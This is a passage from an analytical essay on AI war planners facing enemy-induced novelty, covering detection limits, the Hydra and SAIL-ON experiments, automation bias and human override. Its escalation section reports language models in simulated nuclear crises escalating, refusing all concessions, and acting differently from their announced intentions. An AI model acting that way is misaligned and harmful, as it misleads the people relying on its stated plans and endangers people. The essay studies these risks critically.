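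*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) applies the idea to agents that learn their own simulator. The method compares the state the agent predicts before it sees the new image with the state it infers afterwards, and calculates the threshold from that comparison, so nobody has to set one by hand.

A gap between predicted and actual outcomes can reveal that consequences have changed even when every input looks normal, as with the night drones on the coast highway. But some of those consequences have to happen before the gap appears.

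### What no detector can promise

Detection also has limits that better engineering can't remove. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied detectors that see only ordinary data in training and then face a mixture of ordinary and novel cases. If α is the fraction of novel cases, a simple version of the detector's error is

risk = (1 − α) × (share of ordinary cases flagged) + α × (share of novel cases missed)

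Detection counts as learnable if some algorithm, given enough ordinary data, gets close to the lowest possible risk for every combination of ordinary and novel data under consideration. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this in general when some inputs could be either ordinary or novel.

In the convoy example, the report "column halted, no enemy contact" might arrive on 1% of ordinary nights and on half of the nights when the neighbour closes the road. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed closure, the defender should flag the report only if closures happen on more than about 2% of nights. The defender can't learn how common closures will be from logs of ordinary nights, and in a war the enemy has some control over how often they happen.

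A second theorem shows that detection can also fail under fairly mild conditions when ordinary and novel cases never overlap. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended both results to another common measure, the chance that a detector ranks a random ordinary case as more familiar than a random novel one. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

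Later work is a little more encouraging. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirmed that a lack of overlap between ordinary and novel cases isn't enough to make detection learnable, because any finite set of ordinary examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two. But they proved that detection becomes learnable if every novel case is more than some fixed distance from every ordinary one. They suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well because real data and the usual tests have helpful properties of this kind.

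An enemy has no reason to keep that distance. If it knows roughly what the detector measures, it can look for a novelty that resembles ordinary data, as the gas deal did even though nobody designed it to. The defender's best response is probably to measure more things. Two cases that look identical in the traffic reports may look different once the planner also receives news of the energy minister's visit. The theorems are also about worst cases, so they don't establish how often a real detector would fail.

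### False alarms as a weapon

An enemy can also attack a detector by setting it off with nuisance novelties, which do not harm the plan but can waste the attention of the people who have to check the alarms.

Suppose a headquarters receives 200 ordinary reports a day and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them, producing two false alarms a day. Dangerous novelties arrive once every 100 days, and the detector catches 90% of them, so about one alarm in 220 is real. Now the enemy adds ten harmless oddities a day, such as repainted trucks or strange radio call signs. The detector, working as designed, flags nine of them, and only about one alarm in 1,200 is real.

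The staff could raise the alarm threshold, but they would then miss some real novelties. They could investigate every alarm, but the enemy might want that if each one delays a convoy. Or they could stop paying attention to alarms, in the way that false alarms in the winter of 1939–40 weakened the effect of later French warnings.

A detector based on prediction gaps is less vulnerable, because repainting trucks doesn't change how many vehicles arrive. The defender therefore faces a tradeoff between early warnings that are easy to trigger and late ones that require real damage. Using both makes sense if the early warning leads only to a small response, such as an extra reconnaissance flight, and the late one leads to a change of plan.

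### What SAIL-ON measured

SAIL-ON, the American research programme behind the eight-level novelty hierarchy, provides the broadest evidence on agents that adapt. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* explains that AI systems perform poorly in conditions that troops commonly face, including an adversary's surprise actions. Ten teams designed agents and six designed the tests.

The SAIL-ON programme separated the people who built the agents from the people who chose the novelties, so the builders didn't know what their agents would face. In earlier research, the same people had often done both, so they could prepare an agent for the test, perhaps without meaning to. By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in a military simulation and in three other domains, which differed between agents and included games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds.

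Holder and colleagues describe a trial that begins with ordinary games. At some point the evaluators change something without announcing it, and the games continue. A strong conventional agent plays the same sequence as a baseline. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, introducing the novelty at different points.

They scored detection by how often an agent raised its first alarm after the change rather than before it, how many games it needed, and how often it gave a false alarm. For performance, there were two main ratios:

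reaction = (agent's performance after the novelty) / (baseline's performance before it)

improvement = (agent's performance after) / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

A reaction score of 1 means the agent does as well in the changed world as the baseline did in the old one. An improvement score of 0.5 means the agent does no better than a baseline that can't adapt. The evaluators also calculated both ratios for only the first 10% of games after the change. These early scores matter most in war, because an agent can have an excellent average over a long trial and still lose the opening games.

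Good recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection, since some agents coped without adapting at all. Identifying the kind of novelty didn't help agents adapt much either. An army with a limited budget might therefore gain more from plans that tolerate surprises than from better detection.

Holder and colleagues also found no way to tell in advance how hard a novelty would be. They concede that the firewall makes results difficult for outside reviewers to check, though they consider it essential. They stress that agents that act in their environment can run experiments and learn from the results, while a system that only classifies images needs someone to supply the right answer. War planners are somewhere in between, because a commander can send a patrol to test a theory, but people may die in the test.

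### The Hydra experiment

The closest thing to a direct test of an AI planner that repairs itself used Hydra, a planning agent from the same programme. Its designers had used it in games such as Angry Birds. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues moved it to a military simulator (*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, 2023). Its mission there, based on the film *Top Gun: Maverick*, was to have F-35 fighters destroy a radar station without coming too close to an enemy missile launcher.

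Hydra divides the map into squares about 25 km wide and assumes that the launcher can reach two squares. In a campaign of 20 battles, the researchers raised the missile's range from 40 km to 90 km, or about four squares, after the first battle without telling the agent. The baseline agent kept using the old range. Chance plays a large part in the simulator and the missiles often missed, so the baseline still won 15 of the 19 later battles and lost four. Hydra won 18 of them (95%).

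Hydra's repair works as follows:

1. After each battle, it compares the outcome with its prediction and calculates C.
2. If C is above the threshold, it tries changes from a fixed menu, such as adding one or two squares to the missile's range or subtracting one.
3. For each change, it simulates the plan it has just flown and calculates C again.
4. It keeps the change that best explains what happened and uses the corrected model to plan the next battle.

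In this mission, C was close to a yes-or-no signal. It was 0 if the aircraft survived and the target was gone, and 1 if the missile destroyed the aircraft and the target was still working. In the second battle, Hydra flew through the enlarged danger zone, survived by luck and did not detect the change. It began repairing its model only after losing an aircraft, apparently in the third battle. The model predicted survival with a missile range of two squares and the loss with a range of four, so Hydra adopted four. Its new route took 41 planning steps instead of 33 and stayed clear of the launcher.

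The designers had also marked missile range by hand as the variable to repair. Hydra had to find the new value, but it didn't have to work out whether the cause was the missile, the weather or a spy. Chao and colleagues say that this was a proof of concept and that searching through every variable would take too long. Designers could expect an enemy to extend the range of its missiles, but they probably wouldn't include a neighbour's gas contract among the variables to repair.

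Nineteen battles are too few to establish that Hydra did better. Hydra lost one and the baseline lost four, but if the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 34% of the time. The text also gives two failure rates for the baseline, 37% in one passage and 21% in the table and another passage. The lower rate matches four losses in 19, while the higher would fit seven, perhaps from a different run. The discrepancy matters because a split of seven to one would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

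In a 2024 conference version of the study, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested a broader set of conditions, though the study was not much larger. They used six types of novelty in two simulators, again in campaigns of 20 battles. The baseline this time was Hydra without detection and repair. The table shows results from the more realistic simulator for battles after the novelty was introduced.

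| Novelty | Target destroyed, baseline | Target destroyed, Hydra | Aircraft survived, baseline | Aircraft survived, Hydra | Hydra's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% | 22% |
| Tougher target | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% | 17% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Against the longer missile range, Hydra saved most of its aircraft but hardly ever completed the mission. Its improvement score would be a perfect 1, because the baseline destroyed nothing, but its reaction score would be 0.09, so the improvement score alone would be very misleading. Even before the novelty, Hydra destroyed the target in only 78% of these battles, compared with 100% for the baseline, and the researchers say their model didn't yet capture all of the simulator's ordinary randomness.

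Hydra did much better in another test, where a protected site lay close to the target. After a news report that the strike had hit such a site, Hydra called off later missions. It struck the site in 5% of battles, while the baseline struck it every time.

Some of Hydra's repairs worked even though its diagnosis was wrong. When an advanced enemy fighter appeared and shot down aircraft, Hydra often concluded that the missile's range had grown. It then kept aircraft further from the launcher, which happened to keep them away from the fighter too. This fits SAIL-ON's finding that a correct diagnosis isn't always necessary, but an enemy could exploit such mistakes. If the enemy had only one long-range missile, a single successful shot might lead a planner like Hydra to avoid a large area for the rest of the campaign.

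In the simpler of the two simulators, computing a repair took 7 to 74 seconds on an ordinary Mac. Most of the recovery time was spent waiting for evidence, because Hydra adapts only after a battle ends. The researchers list adapting during a mission as future work.

### Preparing before the enemy acts

Training on varied scenarios can help a planner from its first encounter with something new. Hydra's designers could have randomly varied the missile's range between 20 and 120 km in every training battle, and a planner trained this way would have learned to check the range or stay well clear.

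OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) shows how well this can work. The researchers trained the controller in simulations that varied friction, object size and many other properties. The real hand kept working, though less well, when they put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or prodded it with a stuffed giraffe, none of which the simulations had included. But no opponent was trying to make the hand fail. The Go programs that trained against several kinds of ring attack still lost to new ones.

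Varied tests can also show that a sophisticated planner is little better than a simple rule. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which fires and firefighters appeared and disappeared during the simulation. The organisers tested every entry on arrangements that the contestants hadn't seen. The two best entries, both neural networks, did not significantly beat a rule that always fights the smallest fire. Only three teams entered this part of the contest, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks in general, but it is still sensible to compare any sophisticated planner with a simple rule.

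Generated scenarios depend on what somebody thought to vary. A language model could suggest more variations, such as closures, defections and odd uses of lorries, and engineers could add the plausible ones to the simulator. Each addition makes training slower, and a planner that prepares for everything may become too cautious to win ordinary battles.

As another precaution, a defender can penalize plans that lead to situations the training data don't cover, as *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) does. This prevents errors the planner would otherwise bring on itself, but it also biases the planner against anything unseen, which would make it predictable in war. If it avoids the mountain track because few convoys have used it, the enemy can concentrate on the other two roads. The penalty also doesn't help when the enemy introduces something new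 on a familiar road.

Using several dissimilar planners is more promising than using several copies of one. A model fitted to data on old convoys, a search program and a language model have different blind spots, so they are less likely to miss the same thing. If two planners each miss 10% of dangerous novelties, only 1% will get past both when their errors are independent, compared with 10% when their blind spots are the same.

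Real systems seem to fall between these figures. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers independently write software that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that language models also share errors. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Buying planners from three companies may therefore add less variety than it seems to, especially if all three contain language models trained on much the same text.

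An uncommitted reserve can help even if no one has detected or explained the novelty. The two-road example and the French defeat of 1940 both show how valuable one can be. A planner that scores plans only against listed threats will tend to commit the reserve, so commanders may have to set a reserve size that the planner can't change.

### Human override

An officer who can reject a plan might catch an error that no software has flagged. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov considered the purpose of an attack, which the warning system didn't represent.

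During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew could have refused to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews trusted the automation too much and had too little training in supervising it.

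Evidence on whether people handle novelty better than AI is mixed and soon becomes outdated. Holder and colleagues cite a test in an Angry Birds simulator with altered physics, in which humans still beat the AI agents. Those agents are older and narrower than GPT-6 Astra, which needed fewer actions than the typical human player in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. No public test seems to have compared officers with current AI planners in a wargame whose rules change without notice.

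People may also do worse with an automated aid than without one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. This is automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's output replace one's own checking. An AI planner that misses a novelty likewise gives its users no prompt to respond.

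Skill can fade as well. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Planning is mostly thinking, so headquarters staff who hand it over to AI may lose their skill at it.

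Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in medicine, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The doctors were also looking for something familiar rather than novel.

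These findings suggest that an override is of little use if the staff have stopped planning for themselves. The brigade that kept its officers working out courses of action preserved that skill. Headquarters could also hold regular exercises with the planner switched off, or have officers write down their own estimate before they see the planner's. Both take time, and an AI planner is mainly supposed to save time. Under full deference, none of these measures would help, because nobody would use the override.

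### Which defences work against a first blow

Some of these defences work only after the enemy has used its novelty at least once.

| Defence | Needs an earlier encounter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for unlikely inputs or disagreement | No | Misses novelties that look ordinary; easy to flood |
| Alarms for prediction gaps | Yes, or the start of one | Damage comes before the warning |
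| Updating the model | Yes | The enemy can plant misleading evidence |
| Training on varied scenarios | No | Limited to what somebody thought to vary |
| Dissimilar planners | No | Shared blind spots |
| Uncommitted reserve | No | Weaker against ordinary attacks |
| Human override | No, if someone notices | Overtrust and fading skill |

The Hydra figures can be used to estimate how much repetition matters. Let p be the chance of losing an aircraft in each battle, and suppose that one loss is enough for a perfect repair. Over n battles, the expected losses are

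without adaptation: n × p

with adaptation: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the baseline loss rate of 21%, a planner that can't adapt should lose about four aircraft in 19 battles, and one that can should lose about one. In a single battle, the expected loss is 0.21 aircraft for both, so being able to adapt gives no advantage. If the enemy can put everything into one strike, prediction gaps and updates come too late to help, and the defender has to rely on its reserve, the variety of its preparation and whatever its officers notice.

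Few of the historical novelties were decisive on first use. The Allies at Ypres and Russia after Spiderweb were both fighting effectively again within days, so fast updating would have helped them. It would have helped France much less in 1940, because the French had already sent their reserve north.

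## What happens when both sides plan with AI

An army that wants to surprise an AI planner can use its own AI planner to look for the surprise. This complicates the strong claim, which assumes that people do the inventing while AI planners can draw only on the past. If machines turn out to be better than people at finding surprises, AI planners will be a source of novelty as well as vulnerable to it.

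### Machines that found new moves

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. In the second game it made a move that startled Lee so much that he left the room. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) reports that AlphaGo put the odds of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, based on 30 million moves by expert players. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but it had also practised against itself, which led it to choose a move that those games made very improbable.

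Lee did much the same to AlphaGo two games later. DeepMind also put the odds of his 78th move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79. It estimated its chance of winning at around 70% then, and the estimate didn't drop sharply until move 87. Lee won that game, his only win of the match.

Scharre also describes the poker program Libratus, which made bets of up to twenty times the pot, something human experts rarely do. In another of his examples, the winning program in the AlphaDogfight contest fired while flying head-on at its opponent, a shot that pilots are not allowed to take in training because of the risk of collision. Nobody had programmed it to do this. It learned the tactic in a simulator, where a crash harms no one, so an air force might not want to copy it.

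An older program, EURISKO, worked on something closer to war planning. In 1981 its creator, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, entered a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships under a fixed budget and a long set of rules. EURISKO developed designs by simulating battles, changing the ships and keeping whatever worked. It arrived at a large fleet of slow ships with many small weapons, which looked foolish to experienced players but won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships when they slowed the others down. He stopped competing after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time.

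Lenat weeded out EURISKO's worse ideas himself, and he credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. EURISKO also had an advantage that no general has, because the tournament used the same rules as its simulated battles. A fleet that won in the simulation was therefore very likely to win at the tournament.

*Using an Evolutionary Algorithm to Anticipate Military Technological Surprises* (Rowe and Skalnes, 2019) shows what can happen without such a rulebook. Rowe and Skalnes, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wanted to find surprising military vehicles before an enemy did. Their program describes a vehicle by its weight, volume, power, turning radius, number, material, habitat, shape and age. It starts with random designs, changes one property at a time or mixes two designs, and gives higher scores to vehicles that are rare, cheap, effective in an attack and unlike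 those it has already found.

The top design in one run was a steel plate in space that weighed 10 kg, took up 125 cubic metres and had one horsepower. Ten kilograms of solid steel would fill little more than a litre, so the plate would have to be almost entirely hollow, and it would pose no obvious threat. Most of the other high scorers were plates floating on water. Rowe and Skalnes present the program as a way to suggest things planners may have missed, and they say a user who sees too many plates can raise the cost of plates and run it again. That is sensible, but a person still has to decide which surprises are real. The program also searches only combinations of properties that somebody listed, so it could not suggest a move such as supplying a neighbour with cheap gas.

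Some Chinese military writers expect much more. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI, including 40 that covered its use in decision-making. Some writers predicted that AI would find weaknesses people hadn't noticed and fight with novel tactics that "defy human common sense". One argument is that since AlphaZero learned without human games and beat AlphaGo, AI could learn to predict future wars without studying past ones. On this view, eventually only another AI could defeat such a system.

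The same newspaper also printed many doubts. Its writers pointed out that battlefield data is unlabeled, that the enemy mixes in false data to deceive, and that a chatbot can give only random answers about military subjects missing from its training data. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, concludes that the PLA understands these problems and is betting on AI anyway. He compares the optimists to the air-power theorists of the 1920s who thought bombing alone could win wars. The articles show what Chinese officers were discussing in 2023, but they are not evidence that the tactics exist.

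The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) also lists as an open question what would enable AI to devise strategy and courses of action better than people can.

### The attacker's own uncertainty

A move that is new to the defender is often new to the attacker too. The German command expected so little from chlorine at Ypres that it planned no follow-up, and Khrushchev misjudged how the Americans would react to missiles in Cuba. An attacker's AI planner would have the same trouble forecasting the effect of a move it has no data on.

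Searching through many ideas makes this worse. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler called this problem the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring option from a long list will be disappointed on average, since some options score highly only because the forecast was wrong in their favour.

For example, suppose an attacker's planner scores ideas by the number of enemy trucks they would destroy, after costs. Across all the ideas, the true values average zero with a standard deviation of 10. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of σ, and both follow a bell curve. If the planner forecasts x trucks, the best estimate of the true value is

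corrected value = x × 10² / (10² + σ²)

A forecast of 30 trucks should be cut to about 24 for a familiar kind of attack, where σ might be 5, and to 6 for an entirely new one, where σ might be 20. An attacker that ignores this correction will keep choosing strange plans over ordinary ones that would have worked better. Rowe and Skalnes' steel plate is probably a harmless case of the same mistake.

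The attacker can still have a better forecast than the defender. It may be able to test a new weapon in private. If it runs four trials with independent errors of 20, their average has an error of 10, and the forecast of 30 trucks is now worth 15. It also knows things about its own weapons that the defender has to learn in combat, such as how far a drone flies in the cold, although keeping them secret limits rehearsal. A better simulator also helps, such as one that includes the neighbour's energy ministry when the defender's includes only roads and trucks. And the attacker knows that something new is about to happen, so it can have reserves ready to exploit it.

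The attacker can learn little from private tests about how the enemy will respond. If the attacker wrongly assumes in all four trials that the defender will keep driving down the valley, averaging the results won't remove the error. The attacker's advantage is therefore likely to be largest for weapons, whose physical effects it can measure at home, and smallest for political moves, whose effects depend mostly on how other people react.

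### Human inventors, AI inventors and mixed staffs

In games, people who relied on their own inventiveness to beat an AI planner usually lost. Lee won one of his five games, and the thousands of teams that tried to outwit OpenAI Five won fewer than one game in a hundred. People did much better when they knew how the system had learned, as the Marines did with the detector, or when another program had already found its weakness, as in Go. A human staff facing a capable planner would benefit from studying it before trying to be original.

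If both sides use AI, novelties may become more frequent and last for less time. The night drones, for example, gained the opponent 20 trucks when the defender took three weeks to recover. If the defender's AI cuts that to one week, there is time for only two raids, and the gain minus the costs of development and forgone shelling is

12 × 2 − 40 − 2 × 2 = −20

The drone is no longer worth building. But if the attacker's AI also cuts the development cost from 40 to 10, the net gain is 24 − 10 − 4 = 10, and the drone is worth building again. The attacker would gain less from each idea and need more of them. AI can speed up design much more easily than factories, crew training or negotiations with a neighbour, so this applies best to changes in software and tactics.

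Two AI planners can also produce a situation that neither side intended. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used automatic pricing for the same biology book. One program charged about 1.27 times the other's price, and the other charged slightly less than the first. Both prices rose by about 27% a round until one copy cost more than $23 million. Each rule was reasonable against a human competitor. Opposing planners could fall into a similar loop, and a rehearsal might not reveal it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that states hide what their AI can do, so the first direct clash between military AI systems will probably happen in a real crisis, with miscalculation almost certain. "Almost certain" seems too strong, but neither side will have trained against the other's actual planner.

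Combining people and machines has worked well in some games. Scharre notes that during the 2017 poker match, the human players occasionally found situations that Libratus handled badly. Its researchers ran extra calculations on those situations overnight. People therefore decided to make the repairs, which took about one night. In 2005, two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner probably adds little. But chess has fixed rules, and people may remain useful for longer in a contest where someone can change the rules.

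A 2026 RAND report by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues examines how AI could change four competitions in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, they expect AI to make enemy forces easier to find, but think armies can respond with elaborate deceptions that AI helps to run. Whaley's data suggested that deception adds more to a surprise than novelty does, so helping to run deceptions may be a more important use of AI for an attacker than creating novelty.

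The RAND report also finds that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could gain a significant edge over small numbers of expensive ones. Such a force should cope better with novelty, because it can lose some machines to a new weapon and learn from the loss. An air force with twenty expensive aircraft can't lose many to learn the same way. Burdette and colleagues advise the United States to plan for adversaries that adapt, instead of counting on a lasting lead in AI. They also favour keeping mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and juniors choose how to reach it. Guderian's dash to the coast in 1940 shows how fast such a system can exploit an opening.

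### Prediction, judgment and the cost of human review

*Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 paper by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay in *International Security*, gives an economic reason to keep people involved. It treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. When something becomes cheap, the things people use with it become more valuable, as coffee drinkers buy more milk when coffee is cheap. Prediction needs good data and judgment, which they define as deciding what matters and how much. In the convoy example, the planner can predict hours and losses, but somebody has to decide how many hours of delay one truck is worth.

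Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that full automation suits tasks with good data and clear judgment, such as much of logistics. When the data are good but the judgment is difficult, machines should inform human decisions. When the data are poor and the judgment is difficult, people should decide largely on their own. Goldfarb and Lindsay call automation premature when the judgment is clear but the data are poor, because a machine can act efficiently on a wrong prediction.

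An enemy can move a task from the first group to the last by creating novelty. Driving supplies through the valley was a routine job with good data until the neighbour changed sides. That made the old data worthless, even though the goal hadn't changed. The enemy therefore has some control over which tasks are safe to automate.

Their argument is weaker where they assume that machines only predict. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and tested its own explanations, which goes well beyond filling in missing data from past cases. It also had to infer the puzzles' goals, but a designer had chosen them. Even with a better forecast, an army would still have to decide whether sixty trucks are worth a quarrel with the neighbour.

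Hill and Blair (2025) make the opposing case in *Alien Oracles*. They expect advanced AI to produce excellent plans that commanders can't understand, with the most creative plans being the hardest to explain. A commander must then accept a plan on trust or risk losing to an enemy who does. They cite a 2024 study of a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic. If the defender's planner has already found the answer to a new weapon, time spent reviewing that answer delays recovery by the same amount.

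How much an hour's delay for human review matters depends on the novelty. After the valley road closes, the next column doesn't leave until the following day, so six hours of review won't hold it up. The night drones stop being worth using if the defender recovers within two weeks, and a day of review seldom decides whether that happens. A missile with a new flight path might leave a few minutes to respond, and the delay could then do more harm than any mistake the review prevents. The argument against human review is strongest in air defence and fairly weak in campaign planning.

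Hill and Blair suggest comparing the advice of several independently built AIs, much as artillery crews check one another's calculations before firing. If the AIs agree, their advice goes to the commander as trustworthy, and if they disagree, people investigate. But a brilliant, unusual plan from one AI is unlikely to match the others' plans, so the creative ideas that Hill and Blair want to use quickly would go to slow human review. The method should catch an error that only one system makes, but not a blind spot they all share.

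### What full deference would add

No armed force is known to practise full deference, and there are no data on it from war or controlled exercises, so claims about its effect on novelty rest on argument alone.

Headquarters that share an AI planner could all fail at once. Suppose ten headquarters each have a 5% chance of misreading a new enemy method. The expected number of misreadings is 0.5 whether or not they share a planner. If their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one headquarters misreads the method, but practically no chance that all ten do. If all ten defer to one planner with the same inputs, there is a 95% chance that none misreads it and a 5% chance that they all do. If they all misread it, no neighbouring headquarters is left to raise the alarm or send help.

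Ordinary software has failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but the disruption lasted for days because people had to repair many of the machines by hand. With a shared planner, a correction can also reach every headquarters as quickly as the error did. Whether that makes up for the danger depends on how much the army can lose before the correction arrives.

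Full deference to the AI planner also makes the defender easier to predict. Normally, even an attacker with a stolen copy of the planner has some doubt, because officers might reject its advice. If they never do, the attacker can use the copy to predict what the whole army will do, provided the attacker can also guess the planner's inputs.

Staffs that always defer to an AI planner would presumably also lose the practice they need to notice a bad plan, as evidence from pilots and doctors suggests. They might then be unable to take over when the planner visibly failed. This could be the most lasting harm, because an army can replace an AI planner faster than it can train experienced officers.

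### Escalation

A planner that misclassifies a new situation may recommend doing nothing or may recommend an attack. If the planner from the convoy example classified the silence of sixty trucks as an ambush instead of traffic, it could propose air strikes on the valley. Those strikes would bring the neighbour fully into the war, even though the opponent had only wanted to block a road.

Language models have often acted violently in simulated crises. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five models in one wargame escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a more elaborate test, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies.

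On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their most accommodating action was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of choices. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only one model, Gemini, chose it deliberately, and it did so once.

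GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in only 17% of them. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of its games. Its rivals had come to predict restraint. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced and predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

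The results have drawn much criticism. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND report, says in *AI goes nuclear* (2026) that the simulator appears to reward escalation strongly. Payne's rules support Geist's view, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A refusal to make concessions is therefore not very surprising. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, objects to a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. That rule turned two of GPT-5.2's attacks or threats into all-out war. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

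AI Frontiers also disputes the premise, because political leaders are very unlikely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (Axios, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but points out that models already advise human strategists. How a model frames a crisis could matter even if a person makes every decision.

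Payne's games did not test induced novelty, because every action came from a list that both sides had. He based the two states loosely on the Cold War and writes that completely novel states would test a different question. The nearest evidence is Gemini's failure to foresee how GPT-5.2 would act under a deadline. This shows that a model can rely too heavily on a rival's past behaviour, but the nuclear campaign was on Gemini's list of possible actions. The games also don't show that surprise made the models more violent, since the models escalated in nearly every game anyway.

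Researchers could test this directly by running the same crisis twice and adding to one version an event that the models' instructions don't cover, such as an ally changing sides. They could then compare how far the models escalated, using scoring rules that don't favour aggression. AI might also help to find dangerous sequences of events before a crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that AI's most stabilising use may be to explore where escalation tends to get out of control.

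The attacker also has to weigh the risk of a violent response. The gas deal gains it 59 trucks. If it would lose the equivalent of 1,000 trucks in a wider war, the deal stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a war exceeds 5.9%. That chance is the hardest quantity for the attacker to test, because it depends on how the defender's planner and staff react to something they have never seen.
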